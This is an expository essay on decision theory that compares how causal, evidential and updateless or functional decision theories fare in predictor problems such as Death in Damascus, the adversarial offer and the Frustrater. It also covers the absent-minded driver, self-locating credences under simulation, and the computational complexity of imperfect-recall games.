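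The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had reached a similar verdict a year earlier, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no risk of further demands. FDT recommends refusing, because a good predictor would seldom blackmail a person who refuses. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", because the blackmail has already happened and can no longer be avoided. He concedes that this is not much of an argument, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts. The dispute has changed little since. *Functional Decision Theory* (2026), a hostile essay that refers readers to MacAskill and Schwarz for the details, still argues that the theory is too vague to apply and that its apparent recommendations are plainly wrong.

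More usefully, Schwarz questions what it means for one kind of agent to do better than another. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT do better. Over a lifetime, people known to follow FDT may do better because they receive fewer threats. But that depends on their surroundings, and they would do worse in a world where someone punished them for following FDT.

Schwarz also describes a case in which an agent who follows FDT accepts a large loss for the sake of a benefit he already has. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children, and he is miserable. One reader objected that FDT still does better, since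 this choice makes it more likely that such a man exists. Schwarz replied that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case.

Schwarz argues that an agent can get many of the benefits of FDT by caring about different things. Someone who would rather be ruined than submit to blackmail will refuse on purely causal grounds, and a blackmailer who can predict this will leave them alone. Similarly, if breaking a promise would trouble the traveller in the desert more than losing $100, CDT recommends paying on arrival, and the driver can see that the traveller will pay. This approach doesn't extend so easily to the Omega case, because the agent has promised Omega nothing.

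## Risks that depend on a prediction of the agent's choice

An agent facing Omega's request or the bomb knows exactly what the outcome of each act will be. In other cases the agent is uncertain, and a predictor has set up the outcomes so that whichever option the agent takes is probably bad. In these cases the CDT agent is the one that predictably loses money.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the standard example in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death has an appointment with him the next day. Death wrote the place in an appointment book weeks ago, and the book is never wrong. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he is in the city written in the book.

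Solomon sets the utility of living at 100 and of dying at 0. Under CDT, staying is then worth 100 times the probability that the book names Aleppo, and fleeing is worth 100 times the probability that it names Damascus. Death looked surprised to see the man in Damascus, so the man suspects that the book names Aleppo and leans towards staying. But once he expects to stay, he should think that the book names Damascus, and fleeing looks better. If he then decides to flee, staying looks better again, a problem philosophers call decision instability.

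Following UDT can't save him, since the book will match either policy. The theories disagree in Arif Ahmed's variation, where he has a coin whose result Death cannot predict. Choosing the city by coin toss gives him an even chance of living, so that policy is worth 50, while going straight to either city is worth nothing. A UDT agent would therefore give up almost 50 units of utility to use the coin. A CDT agent would give up none, because the causal values of the two cities always add up to 100, so at least one city is worth as much as the coin toss or more.

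Solomon thinks it reasonable to be indifferent even to a free coin. The coin helps a man if he is heading for the city named in the book but harms him if he is heading for the other one, and he can't tell which is the case. That seems right for someone who isn't yet leaning toward either city. But a man who has settled on Aleppo and trusts the book has reason to think it names Aleppo, so the coin would probably help him.

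### The adversarial offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses the same arithmetic to make a CDT agent pay. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate, and the buyer has no coin or other random device that she can't predict.

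The buyer cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so under CDT he estimates how likely each box is to be full without treating his own choice as evidence. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. That box has an expected value of at least $1.50, and buying it has an expected gain of at least $0.50.

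Whichever box he buys, however, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted it and left it empty. The buyer therefore loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1). He will accept this figure as soon as he has paid, because his purchase is then part of his evidence.

The seller can be less accurate than that. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent still values one of them at $1.125 or more, but the box it buys contains $0.90 on average. For any accuracy above 50%, some prize will lead the agent to buy at an average loss, so it is safe only if it is completely unpredictable, which people generally aren't. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program whose wins against people reportedly outnumbered its losses by 61% over some 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic computer program would be even easier to predict if the seller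 had read its source code.

An additional offer turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. A CDT buyer on Monday treats Tuesday's purchase as something to forecast. He foresees that he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

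Some causalists reply that CDT evaluates one act at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational. CDT agents also change their minds in Newcomb's problem, committing to one box before the prediction and taking both afterwards, but they do so because the prediction removes their influence over the money. Nothing between Monday and Tuesday removes their influence in this way. Causalists who set sequences aside must also explain the loss in the original offer, which involves a single choice.

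A UDT agent compares the policies. Buying a particular box loses $0.25 on average, and declining loses nothing, so the agent declines. If it had a coin whose result the seller couldn't predict, and she didn't penalise using it, the agent would let the coin pick a box and gain at least $0.50 on average. Orthodox CDT permits using the coin only when the two boxes look equally good, and never strictly prefers it.

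### The Frustrater

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells add a safe option worth having. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has divided $100 between the boxes as follows:

| Agent takes | A predicted | B predicted | Envelope predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

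The boxes contain $100 between them in every column, so their causal values add up to 100 and at least one is worth $50 or more. A CDT agent whose utility equals dollars therefore never takes the envelope. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and its errors fall equally on the other two options. Someone who takes a box then wins $7.50 on average. UDT recommends the envelope. (Spencer and Wells assume that the agent can't choose at random, or that the Frustrater detects and punishes it.)

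A similar risk can arise in an everyday commute. A commuter can take either of two highways or a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies from day to day. If commuters think alike, the highway this commuter picks is probably the one everyone else picked too.

Solomon replies that the case for the envelope rests on dislike of risk, which a CDT agent can share. He uses a model from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an agent can be cautious about utility itself. The agent starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome, then adds each successive gain in utility multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this gives ordinary expected utility. Solomon uses *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives less weight to the better outcomes.

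Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. A box then gives at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so it is worth

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25.

The envelope is worth 40, and the risk-averse CDT agent takes it. But an agent that intends to take the envelope should expect the Frustrater to have predicted this, which makes the boxes look safer. If *q* is the probability that the Frustrater predicted the envelope, and it is otherwise equally likely to have predicted either box, each box is worth 25 × (1 + *q*²).

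| Probability that the envelope was predicted | Value of each box | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.00 | Envelope |
| 50% | 31.25 | Envelope |
| 77.5% | 40.00 | Indifferent |
| 90% | 45.25 | A box |

So the reply fails for an agent confident of being predicted to take the envelope. Solomon concedes this, but answers that causalists need only show that taking the envelope can be rational, because the argument that taking it is always best uses the kind of evidence they already reject in Newcomb's problem. A causalist who considers this sort of risk aversion irrational can instead dismiss the appeal of the envelope as a mistake.

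This explains why someone might want the envelope, but risk aversion is a poor substitute for taking account of the prediction. To Solomon's agent, the better box is always worth at least 25. If the envelope held $20, the agent would therefore always take a box, and would win only $7.50 on average. The same agent declines the adversarial offer only if it thinks the chance that the seller expected it to decline is below about 15%.

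### Thinking again before choosing

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce argues that critics stop the CDT agent's deliberation too early. An agent should not act until it has used all the available information about what its acts would cause, including its own inclinations. In Solomon's description of the process, the agent calculates expected utilities, becomes more confident that it will take the option that looks best, revises its beliefs about the prediction to match, and calculates again. It stops when another round would change nothing.

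In Death in Damascus, the man ends up giving each city a probability of 1/2, and both are worth 50. The method has more effect in a case by Andy Egan, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 100 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −1,000 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Paul starts out 95% sure that he isn't one, so pressing is initially worth 45. But he also believes that 90% of people who would press are psychopaths, against 5% of those who wouldn't. As he inclines towards pressing, he thinks it more likely that he is a psychopath, and deliberation leaves him only about 5% likely to press. This is close to most people's view that he shouldn't press at all.

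Causalists disagree about how to assess such an end point. Frank Arntzenius holds that foreseeable regret counts against the option the agent finally takes, but Joyce denies that it does. Critics such as Ahmed object that deliberation should settle on an option.

Thinking further does not lead the buyer to decline the adversarial offer. At least one box always looks worth buying, so he becomes certain that he will buy and assigns probability 1/2 to choosing each box. He makes money if the seller cannot predict his pick, but loses as before if she can foresee how he breaks the tie. She might also leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will choose at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no option is ratifiable in that case, meaning that none still looks best to an agent that knows it will take it.

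Deliberation helps Solomon's risk-averse agent more. Against the 90% accurate Frustrater, the agent settles on taking the envelope with a probability of about 85% and each box with a probability of about 7%. If it acts with those probabilities, it wins about $35 on average, far more than $7.50 but less than the $40 a UDT agent gets.

This matters in Spencer's sequel, Two Rooms, in which the agent can accept $35 or enter a second room and face the Frustrater. An ordinary CDT agent foresees that it would take a box there, so it accepts the $35, although it could have entered and taken the envelope containing $40. Solomon says that a risk-averse CDT agent avoids this because it would take the envelope, which is true if it is sure to do so. But if there is a 15% chance that it would take a box instead, its risk weighting makes the second room worth only about $30 to it, so it also accepts the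 $35.

Another repair is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each prediction. He might consider a range of probabilities, including some on which box 1 is almost certainly empty and others on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the least favourable. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that he would then decline their offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, argues that Spencer and Wells's counterexample fails if evidence can be too unspecific to support exact probabilities. This may be the causalist's best response, but such an agent may refuse both of two opposite bets, even though any single set of probabilities would favour at least one of them.

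### Are average winnings a fair test?

Critics of CDT ask its followers why they aren't rich. The usual answer is that they were in a hostile environment. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells illustrates this with Bluecomb, a case where an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box, while green-eyed Green always takes both. Blue ends up far richer despite forgoing $1,000 each time. Wells argues that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for the same reason as Blue, because they are given better opportunities. If the predictor scans brains, one-boxers tend to have the neural property that it rewards.

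Wells accepts average winnings as evidence when everyone has the same opportunities. This makes the Frustrater awkward for CDT, because everyone who faces it has $140 available. Spencer and Wells make the difficulty clearer with the Semi-Frustrater. An agent presses a white or a black button and receives the contents of the matching box. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects the agent not to choose. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is 90% accurate about right-handed presses and only 50% accurate about left-handed ones. Agents who use their right hand therefore average $15, while those who use their left average $50. CDT recommends the right hand, since it brings $5 more whichever button the agent presses. The room contains $105 in every case, so unequal opportunities can't explain the difference in average winnings.

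In the adversarial offer, the seller puts $3 in both boxes for people expected to decline, but in only one for people expected to buy. Predicted buyers therefore get a worse opportunity, but that can't fully explain the buyers' loss, because every buyer could have declined and lost nothing.

Spencer and Wells defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope here. Borchert and Spencer show in *Newcomb, Frustrated* that it is hard to hold both views. They merge the two problems and give the agent the further option of paying $20 for the envelope. If a predictor expects the agent to pay, it adds $40 to the envelope and to each box. Someone who holds both views should apparently take the envelope without paying. But EDT recommends paying, CDT recommends taking a box, and no weighted average of the two theories' values favours the free envelope. UDT avoids the difficulty because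 it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and it recommends paying in the merged problem.

Whether Bluecomb is a good analogy depends on which facts the predictor uses. Sjölander distinguishes facts that may influence which decision theory a person follows, such as age and education, from facts that the theory may influence, such as eye movements and neural activity. Changing someone's decision theory could change the prediction only if the predictor uses facts that the theory influences.

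The realistic predictors Neal considers sort people into groups. In his game show example, the oracle Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. Nearly all such students take both boxes, so Cassandra leaves the opaque one empty. A contestant who knows this can work out that the box is empty and that taking it alone would get her nothing. Neal then supposes that she has only just begun her studies and doesn't know what the other students do. If she thinks she is typical, her taking one box is evidence that they do the same and that the million is there. But her choice doesn't cause theirs, so on Neal's view she should still take both.

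The two readings of UDT lead to different choices here. UDT takes one box if dependence means evidence, but takes both if it means a logical link, unless the other students reason so much like the agent that her policy determines theirs. The argument for UDT based on average winnings is therefore strongest when the prediction responds to the agent's own way of deciding, as it would if the seller had read her source code.

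### What earns UDT its advantage

EDT updates on everything it observes, yet it does as well as UDT in all the cases where CDT loses money. The table gives average winnings for agents whose utility equals the dollars they win and who have no way to randomize their choices.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial offer | −$0.25 | $0 | $0 |
| The same offer with a $0.20 exit | −$0.20 | $0 | $0 |
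| Frustrater, 90% accurate | $7.50 | $40 | $40 |
| Semi-Frustrater | $15 | $50 | $50 |

The agent in these problems sees no evidence about the prediction before it chooses, so UDT's refusal to update can't explain why it does better than CDT. EDT and UDT both do better because they take into account the dependence between the choice and the prediction.

Choosing whole policies isn't enough either. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT that does this. It no longer pays the $0.20, because a plan to refuse both offers is better than a plan to pay. But if the seller has already made her prediction, a plan to buy one of the boxes still looks worth at least $0.50, so the agent buys. It would decline if it had fixed its policy before the prediction, when the policy could still influence what the seller did. Fixing the policy that early makes the prediction causally depend on it, but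 CDT's advice then depends on when the decision problem begins. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that a trivial earlier choice, such as whether to eat a peppermint, could then change what the agent should do in Newcomb's problem.

Refusing to update does make the agent money in a problem that Wells designed to show EDT performing badly. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, with no added benefit. Taking it for free is worth $1,000 on average. A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent not to pay for the box, and off if it holds the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay for the box. Otherwise, a second coin toss sets the light. The agent may look at the light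 before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, an EDT agent reasons that paying would show that the box holds the cheque, for a net gain of $3,000, while taking the box for free has an expected value of $2,667. If the light is off, paying has an expected value of −$3,667, while taking the box for free would show that it holds the bill, a loss of $4,000. So the agent would pay $3,000 whether the light is on or off, and lose $2,000 on average. Because it foresees this, it pays $2,000 not to look at the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average.

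A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. A UDT agent does the same, because no policy changes how the first coin lands and paying for the box has no benefit.

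## Not knowing which occasion this is: the absent-minded driver

Forgetting can make the best policy conflict with the act that looks best at the time, even when no one has predicted anything. Piccione and Rubinstein showed this with a driver who sits in a bar, planning his way home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

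His plan therefore has to treat the junctions alike. All he can choose is the probability *p* of continuing whenever he reaches one. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting is worth 0, always continuing is worth 1, and tossing a fair coin at each junction is worth 1.25. The slope of V is 4 − 6p, so V peaks at p = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. A UDT driver follows this plan and ends up in the disastrous area on a third of his trips, although always continuing would have taken him to the motel for certain.

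Random choice helps the driver only because he may face the same situation twice without knowing it. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, in problems where this can't happen, some plan without randomness does at least as well as any random one.

### The pull to change the plan

Suppose the driver cannot randomise and has planned to continue at both junctions. When he reaches a junction, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting then looks worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while keeping to the plan is worth 1. He now prefers to exit, although he still wants the same things and has learned nothing since leaving the bar, where he already knew that he would reach a junction. His equal odds also assume that he continues at the first junction. If he exits at junctions, he never reaches the second one, so he must be at the first, where exiting is worth 0.

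The pull remains if he can randomise. Suppose he arrives at a junction expecting to continue with probability 2/3. Every trip includes the first junction and two-thirds of trips include the second, so under SIA his credences (the probabilities he gives to being at each junction) are 3/5 and 2/5. He considers switching to a new value of *p*, for this junction and any later one. If he is at the first junction, the new value is worth V(p), and if he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. On average it is worth

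3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This is 1.6 at his planned p = 2/3 and 1.8 at p = 1/3, so he seems to have reason to exit more often. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every junction averages 1 per trip, less than the original 4/3. The only policy he would never revise by this reasoning is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

The calculation goes wrong because it applies the new probability to later junctions but not to earlier ones. If he is at the second junction, it treats his getting past the first as fixed, although a driver who exits more often would get past it less often. UDT applies the new probability to both junctions, while CDT applies it only to the junction where he is now and keeps the original plan's probability at the other.

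Under CDT, exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4, or 8/5. Continuing from the first junction is worth 2, because a third of the time he would exit at the next one and get 4, and otherwise he would reach the motel and get 1. Continuing from the second is worth 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. The driver has no reason to favour either act, so he can go on randomising as planned. This makes his policy a CDT equilibrium, meaning that no single change of act looks better, given that the agent follows the policy everywhere else.

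Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, conclude that the driver weighs different things when planning and when acting, but that there is no paradox. They hold that a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this assumption is plausible but not the only one possible. They ask why a driver should think that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. CDT and EDT disagree about the same question in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, and the driver's case doesn't settle it.

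### Which credences support the plan

The CDT driver's indifference depends on his credences. The table compares three ways of assigning them when he expects to continue with probability 2/3. The last two columns give the equilibrium he would reach by adjusting his policy and his average payoff per trip at that equilibrium.

| Credences | Chance that this is the first junction | Value of exiting | Value of continuing | Equilibrium *p* | Average per trip |
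|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 3/5 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| SSA | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Always equal | 1/2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

A driver who gives the two junctions equal credence because they look alike ignores the trips that end at the first exit. He exits too often and does no better than if he always went to the motel. Under SSA, he gives each trip the same total weight and splits it evenly between the junctions he reaches on that trip. This makes him slightly too confident that he is at the first junction, so he continues too often, but this lowers his average payoff by less than 0.02 per trip.

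SIA works here because, as Piccione and Rubinstein prove, every policy that is optimal from the start is a CDT equilibrium under SIA credences. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) states the result in terms of UDT, for agents that respond only to what they currently see.

Taylor's proof considers what happens when the agent makes a small change to its policy. Suppose the driver increases *p* by a tiny amount, *ε*. Every trip includes the first junction, where continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting. A fraction *p* of trips include the second junction, where continuing is worth 3 less than exiting. The value of the plan therefore changes by about

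ε × [1 × (4 − 3p) − p × 3] = ε × (4 − 6p),

which is *ε* times the slope of V. The weights 1 and *p* are the expected numbers of visits to each junction, and SIA uses the same weights. If CDT with SIA preferred one act to the other, a small shift towards that act would improve the plan, so the plan could not have been optimal.

The approximation ignores trips on which the change affects what the driver does at both junctions, because their probability is proportional to *ε*². An agent that considers one act at a time can therefore confirm that an optimal policy is worth keeping, but it may also keep a bad policy when improving it requires changing several acts together.

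EDT can also support the driver's plan, but it needs different credences. An EDT driver takes his present choice as evidence of what he does at the other junction. If he used SIA, he would count the effect of the choice once for each junction and also give more weight to trips with more junctions. SSA gives every trip the same total weight, so his estimate of each policy equals V(p), and he continues with probability 2/3. A reply to Taylor's essay extends this result to similar problems.

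### Equilibria that are bad policies

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B twice, can't tell which of the two choices it is making, and doesn't remember the first when it makes the second. It receives 10 if it chooses A both times, 1 if it chooses B both times, and nothing otherwise. If it chooses A with probability *q* each time, its expected payoff is 10q² + (1 − q)². UDT chooses A both times and gets 10.

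A CDT agent that expects to choose B has no reason to switch. Its other choice would still be B, so choosing A now would give it 0 instead of 1. Always choosing B is therefore a CDT equilibrium, though it is worth only a tenth as much as the best policy. Choosing A with probability 1/11 is another equilibrium, because the two acts then look equally good. It is worth about 0.91, less than any other policy. Better credences would not help, since under both SIA and SSA the agent is equally likely to be making either choice.

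EDT avoids this problem because an agent that expects its two choices to match will see that choosing A brings 10. But if the agent makes one choice in a red room and the other in a green room, and assumes that its act in one is no evidence about its act in the other, EDT can also lead it to choose B in both. Dai's revised version of UDT avoids this because it chooses a single plan for both rooms.

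An agent can also end up stuck in a bad equilibrium by refusing a safe payment. Piccione and Rubinstein report a point from Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern that a driver who values his trip at 4/3 in the bar values it at 8/5 once he reaches a junction. The value rises because trips that end in the disastrous area include one junction, while all the others include two. A third of trips end in disaster, but those trips account for only a fifth of visits to junctions.

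Suppose that at every junction someone offers the driver 1.50 to end the trip there. A UDT driver accepts at the first junction, because 1.50 is more than the original plan's average of 4/3. A CDT driver with SIA credences who expects to refuse and follow the original plan values refusing at 1.60, so he refuses and averages 4/3 per trip. Always accepting is also a CDT equilibrium, so CDT permits the better policy but doesn't require him to switch to it.

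A forgetful CDT agent can still do well. In the bar, the driver's choice of plan affects what he does at both junctions, so CDT, like UDT, recommends the best plan. If he remembers the plan and expects to follow it, SIA gives him no reason to abandon it. Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage. So in cases that involve only forgetting, UDT does better than CDT with SIA credences only when the CDT agent had no chance to plan or has forgotten its plan.

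### Suspecting that you are a simulation

If the predictor simulates the agent, Newcomb's problem resembles the absent-minded driver's. The agent chooses once in the simulation and once in front of the real boxes, and can't tell which choice it is making. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this idea can make CDT's choices match the best policy.

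Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. So taking one box is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends it. As with the simulated agent in Omega's game, this assumes that the simulation wants the real agent to have the money.

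The question of credences comes up again when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose it is right 75% of the time, so taking one box is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $251,000. Cooper and colleagues get this accuracy by having the predictor toss a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, counting the simulated choice, just as Sleeping Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails.

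Under SIA, the agent has a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, which makes taking one box better by about $332,667. Under SSA, the chance is 1/4 and the difference is $249,250. The agent takes one box in both cases, but the two assumptions can lead to different choices when the predictor is barely better than chance. A predictor that simulates the agent with probability *s* and otherwise guesses at random is right with probability (1 + *s*)/2. A CDT agent using SIA takes one box whenever that is the better policy, which is at any accuracy above 50.05%. A CDT agent using SSA does so only above about 50.10%.

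### Predictions that are not simulations

A prediction or a twin's behaviour may depend on the agent's policy in a more complicated way. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea faces a Prisoner's Dilemma against her identical twin, Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea receives 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates.

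In one version, Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea before each choice, followed the majority five times out of six and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can then treat herself as one of seven choosers, comprising the six simulations and the real Dorothea. With SIA credences, CDT has three equilibria:

| How often Dorothea cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.08 |
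| About 36% of the time | 1.68 |
| About 88% of the time | 2.19 |

The last is the best of all policies and the middle one is the worst. If a CDT agent thinks she may be a simulation, the best policy becomes available to her, but she may not choose it.

In another version, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time. Theodora cooperates on both occasions with the same overall probability that the medicated Dorothea cooperates, so her probability of cooperating on any one occasion is the square root of that. No fixed number of simulations can reproduce a square root exactly, so the previous method doesn't work.

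Cooper and colleagues handle such cases with what they call generalised generalised thirding. They give each chooser a weight, which must be large enough to reflect how strongly that chooser's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. They set credences in proportion to this weight times the expected number of times the chooser acts. They also specify how the agent's act would change what each chooser does. For exact copies, the method reduces to SIA.

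For the medicated Dorothea, one suitable set of weights gives a 1/6 chance that she is herself and a 5/6 chance that she is Theodora on one of her two occasions. If she is herself, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance of cooperation on both occasions by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to Dorothea. So cooperating is better by 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6. CDT then recommends that she always cooperate, which is also the best policy.

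If the dependence is smooth, a policy is a CDT equilibrium under these credences exactly when its expected utility under the prior does not slope upwards as the policy shifts towards any act. Every optimal policy meets this condition, but some bad ones can too. The slope is also zero at a minimum, which is why cooperating about 36% of the time was an equilibrium in the first version.

This may not persuade a defender of CDT. Dorothea has to be five-sixths confident that she is her sister, mainly because her sister's behaviour depends on hers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves as it does, even something that isn't literally a simulation of it. Their method needs something like this, because ordinary evidence can tell an agent which one it is. For example, twins whose shoes are different colours can each know which twin they are,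 and a CDT agent with ordinary credences would then defect. The argument is stronger when a predictor actually simulates the agent in a situation that looks the same to the agent, and much weaker when the predictor examines only the agent's genes or field of study.

### Where changing the credences fails

The dependence between the agent and the other choosers must at least be continuous, so that a tiny change in policy never causes a jump in their behaviour. Suppose choosing A pays $1, and a predictor also pays $10 if the agent's probability of choosing A is no more than 1/2. The best policy is to choose A with probability exactly 1/2, for an average of $10.50. A CDT agent will randomise only if A and B look equally good. Credences that make them look equal with a $10 prize won't do so with a $100 prize, although the best policy is the same. A rule for credences can solve both problems only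 if it lets credences depend on the size of the prize.

Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that, if dependence can be discontinuous, there is a problem whose only optimal policy is not a CDT equilibrium under any reasonable theory of self-locating belief. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the theory gives some credence to being each exact copy that might exist and none to being in a situation that can't occur.

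The method also requires each chooser to randomise independently once the policies are fixed. Cooper and colleagues use a variant of the adversarial offer to show why, but the problem also arises in the original offer, where the seller charges $1 for a box and puts $3 in each box she expects the buyer not to buy. If she simulates the buyer using the same random numbers he will use, the simulation always does exactly what he does. Every box he buys will then be empty, so the best policy is to buy nothing.

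But if he plans to buy nothing, both boxes contain $3. A CDT buyer reasons that if he is real, buying one gains him $2, and if he is the simulation, buying changes nothing, since the real buyer will decline. Buying looks better unless he is certain he is the simulation, so declining is not a CDT equilibrium, although a UDT buyer declines. If the simulation and the buyer used separate random numbers, buying a box occasionally would be profitable, and the best policy would again be a CDT equilibrium.

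### How hard the best policy is to find

UDT chooses the best policy by definition, but finding that policy can be very hard. If an agent remembers everything, efficient methods can find the best plan for a problem written out as a tree of possible moves. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that if the agent forgets, deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected utility is NP-hard. An efficient method for deciding this would also give efficient methods for a large class of problems for which none is known. This holds even if the game lasts no more than three moves and every decision point looks the same to the agent.

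The difficulty comes from the shape of the value function. In the driver's problem, it was a simple curve with one peak. In larger problems, it can be any polynomial in the probabilities the agent chooses, and can have many peaks of different heights. CDT equilibria under SIA are the points where the value does not slope upwards in any allowed direction, called Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points. They include every peak, but can also include low points where the slope is zero, such as choosing A with probability 1/11 in the game above. Repeated small improvements will lead approximately to one of these points, but it may be a low peak.

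*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares how hard the different solutions are to find. An agent can efficiently find an approximate CDT equilibrium if it needs only moderate precision, but finding an approximately optimal policy is hard even at that precision. Choosing the best equilibrium is also hard.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested methods on 61 such problems, some modelled on AI agents that can't tell tests from real use or must forget private information. A commercial program, which guarantees the best answer if it finishes, finished only on tiny problems. Methods that look for CDT equilibria could handle much larger ones. Regret matching, which favours acts in proportion to how much better they would have done so far, was the most successful. It was often orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient-based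 methods, and its policies were at least as good.

A real agent that wants to follow UDT may therefore have to settle for a CDT equilibrium. It can improve its chances by searching from several starting points. In the game with choices A and B, following the slope leads to A from any starting probability above 1/11, so a random start succeeds about 91% of the time. In larger problems, random starts aren't guaranteed to succeed this often.

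### What remembering is worth

The driver could avoid the problem by buying a device that counts junctions. It would let him always take the second exit and get 4 instead of 4/3, so if his utility equals dollars, he should pay up to $2.67 for it. UDT and CDT agree about this purchase if he makes it in the bar.

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure the benefit of memory by dividing what an agent can get with perfect recall by what it can get without it. For the driver, this ratio is 3. In one of their examples, remembering everything raises the best expected utility from 2/3 to 3/2. Also learning the result of a chance event would raise it to 2, but the measure excludes this further gain because it comes from new information rather than memory.

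The ratio has no general upper limit. Suppose every step looks the same to an agent, and it wins a prize only if it alternates between two acts for *n* steps, where *n* is even, starting with a particular act. An agent with memory always wins, but one without memory can do no better than choose between the acts with equal probability at each step, so its chance of winning is 1 in 2ⁿ. Berker and colleagues show that even estimating the ratio is NP-hard in general.

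Memory can't hurt a single agent that always chooses the best policy, because the agent can ignore what it remembers. But it can hurt an agent that merely reaches a CDT or EDT equilibrium, because remembering more can create worse equilibria. In games with several players, memory can hurt even when every player responds as well as possible to the others.

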